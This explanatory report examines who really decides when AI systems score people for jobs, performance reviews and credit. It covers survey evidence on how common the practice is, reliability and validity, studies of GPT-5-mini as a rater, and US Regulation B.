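# Who decides when AI scores people for jobs, performance reviews and credit

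## What it means for AI to be the scorer of record

Banks score loan applicants before lending to them. Employers score job applicants before interviewing them, and score employees every year or so. They use these scores to make decisions about credit, jobs, pay and dismissals. Loan officers, recruiters and line managers used to do most of the scoring, sometimes with the help of a statistical formula. AI systems now do part of it, and for some applicants and employees they do all of it. It can be hard to tell whether AI did part or all of the scoring in a particular case, even for the people who took part.

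In an invented example, a manager has to review five employees by Friday. Through the year she has kept notes on each one, including projects finished, a complaint from a client and a few remarks from colleagues. She pastes the notes into a chatbot, asks it to rate each person from 1 to 5, and gets back 4, 3, 5, 2 and 3, with a short paragraph under each number. The numbers look about right to her, so she types them into the HR system, which stores them under her name. In March the company works out bonuses from the ratings, and the employee with the 2 gets no bonus.

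The HR system lists the manager as the person who gave the 2, but she never worked out for herself whether the year's work deserved it. She read the chatbot's number and saw nothing wrong with it. The *scorer of record* is the person or system whose score an organisation enters and acts on as its own judgement (a working label, not a legal term). In this example, the chatbot is the scorer of record for all five employees, while the manager supplied the evidence and entered the scores.

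The manager chose the notes and could have changed any of the numbers. Her choice of notes matters a good deal, since leaving out the client's complaint might have turned the 2 into a 3. But gathering evidence about someone is different from judging it, and the power to change a number does little to protect the employee if the manager has no view of her own that could prompt her to use it. A rough test is whether she would have entered a 3 just as readily if the chatbot had returned one from the same notes. If so, the chatbot set the rating. If she would have stopped and thought that the year had been worse than that, she had made her own assessment and is the scorer of record, however much help she had. The test is hard to apply because the HR system holds the same entry either way, and the manager may not know herself what she would have done.

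Her case lies at one end of a range. The same review could involve AI in four ways:

1. The manager decides on the ratings and has the chatbot draft the comments that go with them.
2. She settles on a rating, asks the chatbot for advice, and thinks again where the two differ.
3. The HR software fills in a default rating for each employee, which stands unless she changes it.
4. The AI's number goes in as the rating, and nobody makes a separate assessment.

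An AI's number changes from advice to a default when the manager has to act to depart from it rather than to adopt it. A default becomes a decision when nobody examines it, even if nothing in the software changes. The manager's case therefore counts as a decision, although she typed every number herself. Some employers forbid managers to let AI assign ratings in this way, and data protection law makes its own distinction between advice and decision.

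Employers seem to misjudge where they are on this range. *Recruitment rewired* reports what the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers believed that their hiring tools only supported decisions, but the evidence they produced suggested to the ICO that the tools were often making them. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and also gives the recruiting manager the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice looks properly at the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

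So when one manager uses one tool on one batch of applications, the AI advises on the green candidates and decides on the red ones. The same tool can therefore be on different steps for different candidates. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with the CVs also available, before choosing. That recruiter is the scorer of record for both rejected and successful candidates. These findings are limited because the employers came forward voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or follow what happened to candidates. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless, though, so practice among employers in general may be worse.

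### How three kinds of tool produce a score

A credit scorecard is the oldest of the three and the easiest to follow. The lender takes a large number of past loans, some repaid and some in default, and fits a statistical model (usually a logistic regression) that estimates the odds of repayment from facts about the borrower. It then rescales the result into whole points, so that each attribute carries a fixed number of points and the score is their sum. A common way to scale is to let every 20 points double the odds. If 600 points stand for 30 borrowers who repay to each one who defaults, then

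score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds / 30)

and 620 points mean odds of 60 to 1, while 580 mean 15 to 1.

Suppose an applicant gets 210 points for no missed payments, 205 for ten years with the same bank and 165 for having used most of her card limit. Her total is 580, which corresponds to a default risk of one in sixteen. The lender's cut-off is 600, so it refuses her. If she had used less of her limit, she might have got 190 points for that item, and her total would have been 605. Real scorecards tend to have 10 to 20 such items, but the arithmetic is the same, and anyone with the table can redo it.

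A trained hiring classifier gives a probability, such as 0.64. To build one, the developer collects past applications with a label for each (the firm hired this person, say, or this person stayed for two years), turns every application into a set of numbers, and trains a model to estimate how likely a new applicant is to get that label. The employer still has to pick a threshold to turn the score into a decision, and that threshold often depends on the volume of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* include a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. If such a company had room to interview 500 people, the threshold would be the 500th-highest score, and 0.64 could be enough one year and too low the next. Employers don't read every application partly because reading 10,000 at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

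Some products that employers buy under this heading don't learn from past outcomes. The "fit" scores that the ICO describes are closer to a scorecard, because the recruiter sets the weights for traits such as being adaptable or resourceful, and the software then looks for signs of those traits in written applications and skills tests. Some automatic rejections don't involve a score. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the ICO treats these as applying a fixed rule without evaluating the person.

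The third kind is the large language model, which powers the manager's chatbot. Developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train it further to follow instructions. When the manager pastes in her notes and asks for a rating, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For the rating, it might give "2" a probability of 0.5 and "3" a probability of 0.4, with the other digits sharing the rest. The software then picks one, usually partly at random, so the same notes can produce a 2 on one run and a 3 on another.

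Nobody has set how many points a client's complaint takes off, or trained the model on which of this company's employees turned out well. The meaning of a "2" depends on the wording of the request and on how people use rating scales in the text the model learned from. If the manager had added that a 3 means "met all targets", the ratings might have been different. Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which may make the rating more consistent, but there is still no fixed table of points behind it. The model generates the paragraph under each rating in the same way as the rating itself. A lender can use its scorecard to show where the 580 came from, but the manager has nothing comparable for the 2.

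### How common the practice is

The figures journalists quote most often come from Resume Builder, a company that sells résumé services and so has an interest in the subject. It commissioned the polling platform Pollfish to survey 1,342 full-time managers in the United States online, starting on 24 June 2025. Participants had to be at least 25, have people reporting to them, work at a company with more than 11 employees, hold at least an associate degree (a two-year college qualification) and have a household income of at least $75,000. These filters favour well-paid office managers, who are also likely to be among the heavier users of chatbots. In its published method, Resume Builder mentions neither weighting nor a margin of error.

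Of all the managers, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them, which is about 61% of the whole sample. Most of the striking numbers are shares of the AI users only, so they are lower as shares of all the managers. The right-hand column below multiplies each published share by 61%.

| What managers reported | Share of those who manage with AI | Approximate share of all managers |
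|---|---|---|
| Use AI to assess performance | 91% | 56% |
| Use AI to determine raises | 78% | 48% |
| Use AI to determine promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Use AI to determine layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Use AI to determine terminations | 64% | 39% |
| Let AI decide without human input, often or always | 21% | 13% |

Press coverage has mixed up these groups. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported that "6 in 10" managers use AI at work, but that figure is the share who use it on their staff.

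Even with the right base, the upper rows don't show how many managers have handed scoring over to AI, because "using AI to determine raises" could cover any of the four steps. Axios, in *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds*, pointed out that a manager might be organising data for a review or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. The last row comes nearest to the question, but 13% of a sample like this one is a weak basis for a claim about American managers in general. The figure may also be too low, because a manager who pastes, reads and types would quite possibly answer that a human had been involved. Nearly all of the AI users told Resume Builder that they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, but a manager can't disagree without first forming an opinion. The invented example does look ordinary in one respect in the survey, since 53% of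 the AI users named ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, as their main tool, and only 32% of those who manage people with AI had formal training in doing so ethically.

Better samples exist for a broader practice, "algorithmic management", meaning the use of software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about it. About 90% of managers in the United States worked at firms with tools that evaluate workers by setting targets, rewarding or sanctioning performance, or keeping a leaderboard, compared with 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. Across all the countries, 23% of firms had tools that reward good work and 14% had tools that sanction poor work. The definition also covers software that doesn't use AI. The American figure is well above the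 65% of Resume Builder's managers who use any AI at work, which suggests that the definition takes in a lot of ordinary software.

Workers report much less of this than managers do. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) draws on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Interviewers asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things a supervisor normally does. Among workers, 12% said a system ranked them against their colleagues, and 13% said one awarded them points or prizes for performance. Seven percent said a low enough rating could automatically cancel their shifts, and the share ranged from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain. According to a companion brief, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring,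 algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), this kind of automatic evaluation is most common in finance, retail and wholesale, hospitality and information technology.

The gap between the two surveys has at least two causes. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues point to the OECD's wider definition. The surveys also count different things. A firm that keeps a leaderboard for its sales team counts as a user in the OECD survey, though most of its staff may never appear on one. The European workers' figures are more useful for the last step on the range, because the question specified little or no human input. But both surveys would probably miss the manager with her five sets of notes, because her employer never provided a rating tool and the employee who received the 2 has no reason to think that anyone but the manager chose it.

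In hiring, the ICO's evidence shows how the last step comes about, but not how often it happens. The ICO does cite a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals automated rejections entirely, but Zinc, like Resume Builder, sells to the market it surveyed. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) quotes an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected more AI and automation in their recruitment over the next five years.

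Headline figures on AI use are least useful for working out who decides in lending. The European Banking Authority (EBA), in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), found that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. It lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate share for it. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, a newsletter article by European bank supervisors, describe a strong increase in AI use cases, including credit scoring, between 2023 and 2024. Neither finding shows how often a score decides a loan application. The EBA counts preparing meeting minutes as a use of AI, so a bank could be in the 92% without using AI to score borrowers. A bank that uses an old-fashioned points table might not count as an AI user, even if its cut-off rejects applicants before a loan officer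 opens their files.

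## Which of these judgements can be measured

A lender that grants a loan eventually learns whether the credit score was a good guide, because the borrower either repays or defaults. The manager who entered a 2 for her employee has no such check, since nothing that happens next year will show that the work deserved a 3. Most of the evidence in favour of scores comes from decisions like the lender's, and it's easy to apply it to decisions like the manager's without noticing the difference.

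The *criterion* is the later, observable outcome used to check a score. Loan default is among the clearest criteria. The lender still has to decide what counts as a default, such as whether to include a borrower who falls 90 days behind and then catches up. But once the lender has decided, two analysts with the same records will count the same number of defaults, and they can use that count to test any score, whether from a loan officer, a points table or a chatbot.

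Many judgements about work can be measured only in part. A salesperson's revenue is easy to count, but it depends partly on her territory, and if she oversells, somebody else may have to handle the complaints. Length of employment is also easy to count, which makes it a convenient label for training a hiring model. An employer that selects for it will probably get people who stay, but data on who stayed can't show how closely staying is related to doing good work in that job.

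Some assessments have no criterion, meaning no agreed outcome that could later show them right or wrong. This report calls them *subjective judgements*. Cultural fit is an example. Suppose a firm hires someone despite doubts about her fit, and she spends her first year arguing with her team about how the team works. An interviewer who doubted her may take the arguments as proof that he was right, while another may think the team needed them. Later promotions are often not an independent check on ratings of "promise", because the people who decide on promotions have read those ratings. "Exceeds expectations" depends on what the manager expected, which she may never have written down.

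Subjective judgements can still be better or worse. A performance review that ignores half the year is a bad review, and the employee can object to it. But nobody can collect a thousand subjective ratings and calculate how many were correct. An employer can reduce the problem by agreeing on a target in advance, such as 40 support tickets a week with few reopened. It can then measure whether people meet the target, but not whether the target captures what makes someone good at support.

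### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement on another day or with another rater. *Validity* is how well the score measures what its users want to know. Ranking applicants by the number of letters in their surnames would be perfectly reliable but have no validity. More realistically, a model that has learned which applicants past recruiters liked may score the same application 0.64 every time, but if confident prose was mostly what impressed those recruiters, the score will measure how confidently the applicant writes.

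A score that is mostly random can't predict anything, so poor reliability limits validity. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

where a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If a perfectly reliable test has a true correlation of 0.50 with job performance, and the employer measures performance by supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.60, it will observe a correlation of only about 0.39. The formula doesn't work in the other direction. Raising reliability to 1 removes the random error but leaves the true correlation wherever it was, which may be zero.

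Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, gives figures for both properties in hiring. He reviews nearly 20 studies and strongly favours machine learning. When different people score the same applications, their scores correlate at about 0.60, and machine scores correlate with human scores about as well. Machine scores also correlate with later outcomes, such as job performance, at about 0.20, or 0.40 after the usual statistical corrections, which is similar to tests of mental ability. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the differences between people, and one of 0.40 accounts for 16%. Such scores are useful to a firm that hires hundreds of people a year, but they can be far off for any one person.

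Agreement with human raters shows that a model can replace them, but not that their ratings were right. A model trained on recruiters' ratings learns whatever the recruiters rewarded and applies it evenly, so Campion goes too far in arguing that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias. The correlation with later outcomes is better evidence, but many hiring studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are themselves subjective. A score that correlates with those ratings predicts what supervisors will think of people, which employers may well want to know, but not necessarily how well those people work.

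An employer can also support a score without data on later outcomes, by showing that the test covers what the job requires. This is called *content validity*. For example, a test for a customer support job might ask the applicant to answer a difficult customer. Content validity can justify the choice of what to assess, but it does less to justify the score itself. It hardly helps with cultural fit, because people disagree about what a test of it should cover.

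### No outcome for the people turned away

Even a clear criterion can be checked only for the people who were accepted. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600, and sees 30 of those borrowers default. It knows that 5% of its borrowers defaulted, but it has no such figure for the 400 applicants it refused. If 370 of them would have repaid, the lender will never find out, because its accounts record the losses from mistaken approvals but not the mistaken refusals. The applicant with 580 points in the earlier example had an estimated default risk of one in sixteen, so she would very likely have repaid, but the lender can't confirm this from its records.

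Hiring has the same problem on a larger scale. The company in the ICO's evidence with 10,000 applications for 100 places will have performance records for at most 1% of its applicants. If it trains its next model on those records, the model will learn only from people the previous model selected. A lender can get around this by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and counting the defaults, and it can estimate the cost in advance. An employer could also hire a few low scorers, but it would probably find that harder to explain to the managers who would supervise them.

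Selection can also make a good score look worse than it is. If a firm hires only from the top 5% of scores, the people it hires have nearly the same score, so most of the differences in their work will come from other things. The correlation between their scores and their performance may be close to zero even if the score would have separated good from bad workers in the whole pool. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. So neither a low correlation among the people hired nor a low default rate among approved borrowers is enough to show whether a score works.

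### The case for scores

For more than 70 years, psychologists have run versions of the comparison between an AI score and a careful expert who knows the case, and the experts have mostly done badly.

Grove's *Clinical versus statistical prediction* credits Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, with putting the question at the centre of applied psychology. When Meehl published his book on the subject in 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula did as well or better in all of them. The clinicians always had the information that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more. Many of the formulas weren't the best available.

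Later reviews also favoured mechanical methods, but less strongly. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They were also usually much cheaper to run.

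*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the review closest to this subject. It covers 17 studies of employees and students in which the same evidence about the same people, such as test scores and interview ratings, was combined both by a formula and by expert judgement, and both predictions were compared with what happened later. Kuncel and colleagues included a study only if both methods predicted the same outcome and the formula used no information that the expert lacked. They also excluded formulas whose makers had picked the predictors after seeing which ones worked. For job performance, the correlation between prediction and outcome was more than 50% higher for the formulas than for the experts. That is the difference between, say, 0.20 and 0.30, and it doesn't mean that the formulas made 50% fewer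 mistakes.

Experts predict less well than formulas mostly because they are inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter believes that a work sample should count twice as much as an interview. She applies this to the first candidate, but the second interviews brilliantly, and she lets the interview decide without quite noticing that she has changed the weights. If such changes reflected real insight into particular people, they would improve her predictions. But Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which experts' departures from a fixed weighting added little or nothing, so a manager who overrides a test score on a hunch is assuming that she is an exception. The same research found that if a statistician works out the average weights behind an expert's past judgements and applies them mechanically to each case, the formula predicts better than the expert.

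Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. Someone still has to conduct the interview, notice that the candidate avoided a question, and record that in a form the formula can use.

The case for scores is also strong in performance reviews, because human ratings depend heavily on the rater. In a 2000 study of how managers were rated, Scullen, Mount and Goff separated the effect of the manager's performance from the effect of the individual rater, and attributed more than half of the variation to the rater. Some raters are generous, some are harsh, and some care a great deal about punctuality. An employee who got a 2 might have got a 3 and a bonus from a different manager for the same year's work.

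An employer could reduce some of this error without AI by averaging the ratings of several managers. If two managers' ratings correlate at 0.60 and their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of 0.75. With three managers, it rises to about 0.82. But few employers would want to pay three managers to review each employee thoroughly.

These results apply to a particular AI score only if it meets three conditions. The most important is a criterion, an outcome the score can be checked against, because "more accurate" has no meaning without one. The studies in Kuncel and colleagues' review all had a criterion, though it was sometimes a supervisor's rating. The formula must also treat every case the same way, because most of its advantage comes from that consistency. Finally, its weights need some support, from past outcomes or at least from a sensible prior choice, in a population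 that resembles the one it will score.

A credit scorecard meets all of these conditions. A hiring classifier may, depending on its label. The chatbot that rated the five employees meets none of them reliably. Kuncel and colleagues define a mechanical method as a formula that someone applies in the same way to each case, and software does not necessarily fit that definition. A chatbot that reads a page of notes and produces a number may weigh a client's complaint heavily for one employee and lightly for the next, as the recruiter did with her interview.

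Scores can serve a purpose even when there is no criterion to check them against. An employer might reasonably want two employees with the same record to get the same rating, for fairness, whether or not anyone can show that the rating is accurate. This argument supports using an AI scorer only if its ratings are consistent.

### GPT-5-mini as a rater of performance

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) is the best recent test of a language model in this role. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated people in three studies, starting with a judgement that has no agreed standard and ending with one that has a correct answer.

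In the first study, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prompt gave the name of each executive and company but no performance figures. On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% of the executives got the middle rating, and almost nobody got either of the bottom two. Human managers produce much the same pattern. Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to rate by fifths, with a 1 for anyone among the worst 20% of S&P 500 chief executives. It gave a 1 to only 0.2% of them, or one person, when the instruction called for about 100. When it rated the executives in groups of five, the share rose to 0.8%, or about four people.

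The model failed to follow the instruction, because a fifth of any group must be in its bottom fifth. It is harder to say whether any single rating was wrong because, as Rilke and Sliwka point out, nobody has an objective way to weigh, for example, a company's current profits against its future value. They suggest that the model learned to rate generously from its training text, since people tend to write positively about leaders and avoid harsh verdicts. If so, an employer that uses a chatbot to correct its managers' lenient ratings could get the same leniency from the chatbot.

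In the second study, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write applications for three entry-level jobs at five assigned levels of quality, then had a separate instance of the model rate them without being given the level. On the ordinary scale it was lenient again, and mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. Its ratings were off by about three-quarters of a point on average when it rated one application at a time, and by about half a point when it was given five together. When it was given five together and asked to rate them by fifths, it put close to 20% of the applications in each category, which was the correct share.

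This is a real improvement on the first study, but the standard is odd. Rilke and Sliwka produced the "bottom 20%" applications by asking GPT-5-mini to write them at that level. In the published example, the applicant has used Excel "a bit" and hopes to contribute "in small ways". The study shows that the model can recognise the kind of text it produces when asked for a weak application. Because the applications didn't come from real people, the study can't show who would have done the job well.

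In the third study, ratings could be checked against workers' actual scores. In an earlier experiment, online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Other participants then rated each worker from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was the percentage of images the worker had typed correctly. The raters saw the worker's result for only one page, chosen at random, along with the average for all workers (42.5%) and the spread around it (a standard deviation of 15.5 points). Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information.

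Suppose a worker got 3 out of 10 on the page that the rater saw. The obvious rating is 30, but that puts too much trust in ten images. The worker may have had an unlucky page, or one with a short time limit. The average worker scores 42.5, so a result of 30 on one page is more likely to come from someone a bit better than 30 than from someone a bit worse. The *Bayesian benchmark* is the best estimate that takes both facts into account:

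estimate = average + weight × (page result − average)

The weight depends on how much workers differ compared with how far a single page's result can be from a worker's full score. If pages were perfectly accurate, the weight would be 1 and the estimate would be 30, while if they were pure noise, the weight would be 0 and everyone would get 42.5. A result on ten images typically misses a worker's full score by around 15 points, about as large as the spread between workers, so the weight should be near one half. That gives 42.5 − 0.5 × 12.5, or about 36.

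GPT-5-mini's ratings almost exactly fit the line 20.2 + 0.525 × page result, which gives 36 for this worker, and they did not change when a bonus depended on them. Human raters with the same evidence gave an average of about 35 or 36 when nothing depended on the rating, and about 45 when they knew it would set the worker's bonus.

Without the bonus, the average human rating was also close to the benchmark, but people who saw the same page result gave very different ratings. The page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in the human ratings and 99% in the model's. After an adjustment for how misleading the page had been, the model's ratings were therefore closer to the workers' true scores, by about 9 points without the bonus and about 13 with it. Earlier studies comparing formulas with experts found the same pattern.

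This result is too narrow to apply to performance reviews in general. The model had only one number to interpret, so it never had to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a late project and a grateful client, which is where human judges go wrong. The human raters were online participants who knew nothing else about the worker, whereas a real manager usually knows much more. A rating that matches the benchmark can also still be unfair to the worker. By a rough calculation, even the best estimate from one page would be more than 10 points off for about one worker in three.

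Rilke and Sliwka also had the model rate these workers on the ordinary five-point scale. With the same objective evidence, its leniency mostly disappeared, but it gave 56.5% of them the middle rating, "meets expectations". The researchers hadn't specified how many images a worker was expected to get right. When they had the model rate the workers by fifths instead, the bunching in the middle also disappeared. Even with good data on what someone did, a rating in an annual review isn't a measurement if the scale refers to expectations that nobody has set.

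### Whether a model repeats its own ratings

GPT-5-mini was almost perfectly consistent in the typing study, where the evidence pointed to one answer, but much less consistent elsewhere. On the scale of fifths, it scored the same job applications about half a point lower on average when it read them in groups of five than when it read them singly. Its ratings of the same chief executives rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 points when it read them in groups.

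The manager in the earlier example pasted in notes on all five employees together. If she had pasted them in one at a time, the ratings might have been different, and she had no reason to think she was making a decision. Rilke and Sliwka recommend rating people in batches, because in their application study it brought the ratings closer to the assigned quality. That is sensible advice where a right answer exists, but for a subjective judgement, the manager has no way to tell which set of ratings is better.

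An older experiment shows that adding a candidate can change how likely a model is to choose one of the others. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and pick one candidate for a job with two equally important requirements. For a nursing post, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had six and three. They then added a third candidate with two and five, who should not be hired because she was worse than the first on both counts. Her presence made both models more likely to choose the first candidate, even though her application contained no information about the other two.

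Valkanova and Yordanov found the effect in all six occupations they tried, except with GPT-4 on mechanical engineers, where it appeared once they changed the third candidate's qualifications. It persisted even when the prompt included an explicit warning. Human recruiters show the same tendency. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit it by sending in a second, slightly worse CV under another name to make the real one look better.

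The order of the candidates also affected the results, strongly enough that Valkanova and Yordanov ran every comparison in all six possible orders and averaged the results. A recruiter who pastes in three CVs once gets the result for only one of those orders. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models may be less sensitive to order. But GPT-5-mini's sensitivity to grouping suggests that the general problem remains, and an employer can't assume that a newer model is free of it without testing that model on the employer's own material.

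The manager could run such a test with little effort by submitting the same notes ten times, shuffling the employees, rewording the request and checking whether the rating stays at 2. If it changes to a 3 half the time, the rating reflects her choice of prompt as much as the employee's year. Averaging the ten runs would remove much of the random variation, but not the errors that all ten share, such as lower ratings for people whose self-assessments are dully written. So even if the rating is reliable, she still wouldn't know whether the employee deserved it.

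### Credit scoring and "judgmental systems" in US law

American credit law has distinguished between scores with evidence behind them and other judgements since long before language models. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognises two kinds of system for evaluating borrowers. One is an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets four conditions for it:

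1. It rests on data that compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes.
3. They developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions weaken.

Everything else is a "judgmental system". The distinction depends on evidence, whether a person or a computer does the evaluating. A points table that a bank manager made up without evidence would be judgmental, even if a computer applied it to every applicant.

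Under the fourth condition, the lender must keep using the criterion after it has adopted the score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the version in force since July 2026, describes how a lender might check its system. It can calculate the share of borrowers in each score band who fall behind on payments, or look for signs that current applicants differ from those on whom it validated the system. If borrowers with 620 points defaulted as often as those with 580, the lender would have to fix the scorecard. Even a lender that bought its system from someone else must check it with its own data once it has enough.

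Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot and asks how risky the borrower is on a scale of 1 to 10. On a plain reading of the four conditions, the chatbot's rating is judgmental. The model's developers trained it on general text, not on a comparison of good and bad borrowers, and they didn't build it to evaluate credit. A lender could later test the ratings against defaults among its own borrowers and might find that they predict well. That would help meet the third and fourth conditions, but it wouldn't change how the model came to produce the ratings.

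The lender could also treat the chatbot's rating as one more fact about the applicant, like the length of time with the same bank, and fit a statistical model to past loans to set how many points the rating gets. If the rating does not predict repayment, it gets no points. The resulting scorecard might well qualify as empirically derived, because its weights would come from the lender's own repayment data. The chatbot's rating would then be an input, and the scorecard would produce the official score. The lender would still have to keep the chatbot's model and prompt fixed, or check the rating again whenever either changed, since a 7 from one version may not mean the same as a 7 from the next.

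BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that the legal definition of an empirically derived system only determines how a system may use an applicant's age. Lenders may lawfully automate decisions with a system that doesn't meet the definition. An empirically derived system can give points for age directly, provided that it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. In a judgmental system, the lender can consider age only case by case, as it bears on some other element of creditworthiness, such as whether a borrower's income will last beyond retirement. Under both systems, the lender must give reasons to applicants it refuses.

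A lender that uses a chatbot could still break that narrow rule without meaning to. A language model can work out an applicant's age from a date of birth, a graduation year or a remark about retirement, any of which may appear in an application. The lender would have to make sure that age hadn't lowered the rating in a way the rule forbids, and it couldn't rely on the chatbot's written explanation to show this.

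## Why an AI score is taken for an impartial verdict

An employee who gets a 2 from a manager he has argued with will probably suspect a grudge. If he hears that the number came from software, he may still think it's wrong, but he can't easily blame the argument. It's tempting to go further and trust the number because nobody's feelings went into it. People rarely spell out the reasoning, but it seems to go roughly like this:

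1. The system has no stake in the outcome.
2. It treats everyone alike.
3. So it is impartial.
4. So its verdict is correct.

The two premises are partly true, but they support much less than the conclusion.

### No stake and equal treatment

A chatbot has a real advantage as a rater because it doesn't work alongside the people it rates and gains nothing if one of them loses a bonus. In Rilke and Sliwka's typing study, human raters became more generous once a worker's bonus depended on the rating, while GPT-5-mini's ratings stayed the same.

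The people around the system do have a stake in the ratings, though. The employer has a budget for bonuses. The vendor wants the employer to renew the contract, which may not happen if the tool gives low ratings to staff whom managers like. The manager may have her own reasons for keeping some notes and not others. All of them can influence the ratings without changing any by hand, because they decide what goes into the system and what it scores.

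A model can also lean one way without benefiting from it. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models rate their agreement with pairs of opposite statements in 12 languages. One pair compared male and female managers. All ten models leaned towards women, mostly because their disagreement with the claim that men are more effective was stronger than their agreement with the claim that women are. Another pair compared how well AI-assisted and human-only hiring identify top candidates. All ten models leaned towards AI, with average scores between 0.29 and 1.04 on a scale from −2 (strongly for humans) to 2 (strongly for AI).

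The second result may not be a mistake. Formulas have often predicted better than experts where outcomes could be checked, and the models may have learned this from their training text. But the statements didn't specify a tool or job, and a careful adviser would want to know both before taking a side. A manager who asks a chatbot whether to let AI help with hiring will probably get some encouragement, but it won't be an independent opinion.

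"It treats everyone alike" usually means that the system applies the same rule to everyone. A credit scorecard does this, but a chatbot may not, since its rating of one person can depend on who else is in the same batch. Even a fixed rule can be unfair when people's circumstances differ. Suppose two employees each finish one project a month when working, but one spends four months of the year on parental leave. A formula that counts finished projects gives her 8 and her colleague 12. Her manager would know the reason, but the formula can allow for it only if its designers thought of leave. LaViers (2021) cites earlier research in which employees worried that AI evaluation would take their performance out of context.

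The data can also carry unequal treatment into the rule. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that marks women down because women have tended to leave the firm sooner. The records may be accurate, and the algorithm may apply the same rule to every applicant. But if women left because the firm was sexist or rarely promoted them, the algorithm penalizes new applicants for the way the firm treated women who worked there before.

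### The choices behind a score

Suppose a company scores its support staff on customer relations. It gives each person up to 100 points for reply speed and up to 100 for customer satisfaction, then takes a weighted average. Dana gets 80 for speed and 50 for satisfaction. If speed counts for 70% and satisfaction for 30%, her score is 71. If the weights are reversed, it is 59. The company rates anyone who scores under 60 as "below expectations", so whether Dana gets that rating depends on the weights.

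Somebody chose those weights and the number 60. Before that, somebody set the target by deciding that good customer relations meant speed and satisfaction rather than, say, how rarely customers came back with the same problem. Somebody also chose the data, perhaps a survey that only annoyed customers bother to answer. If the manager uses a chatbot, she makes some of these choices when she words her request.

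These choices may all be sensible, and making them in advance protects employees. If the company fixed the weights in January, nobody chose them in December to get rid of Dana, and it would be fair to call the score impartial in that limited sense. But the protection depends on the choices staying fixed. A manager with a chatbot can reword her request and run it again until she likes the ratings, and the HR system will hold only the last set. She may do this innocently, because the first set looked odd to her.

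An impartial process can still be wrong, even when everything about it stays fixed. If a company promoted people by drawing names from a hat, everyone would be treated alike and no one's interests would affect the result, but nobody would think the draw had found the best candidates. A credit scorecard deserves more trust than a hat because the lender has repayment records to support it, which a subjective judgement lacks.

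### Mechanical objectivity and trust in numbers

The habit of trusting a procedure because it keeps people's wishes out of the result is much older than AI. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call it *mechanical objectivity*. *Objectivity* (2007) traces it through scientific atlases, the books of pictures from which doctors and naturalists learned what a normal skeleton or a typical plant looked like. Eighteenth-century illustrators often corrected a specimen's flaws to show the ideal type. In the nineteenth century, many scientists came to distrust such corrections because an observer might be tempted to make the picture fit his own theory. They turned to photographs and tracing instruments, and some printed images with visible blemishes because they didn't trust themselves to retouch them.

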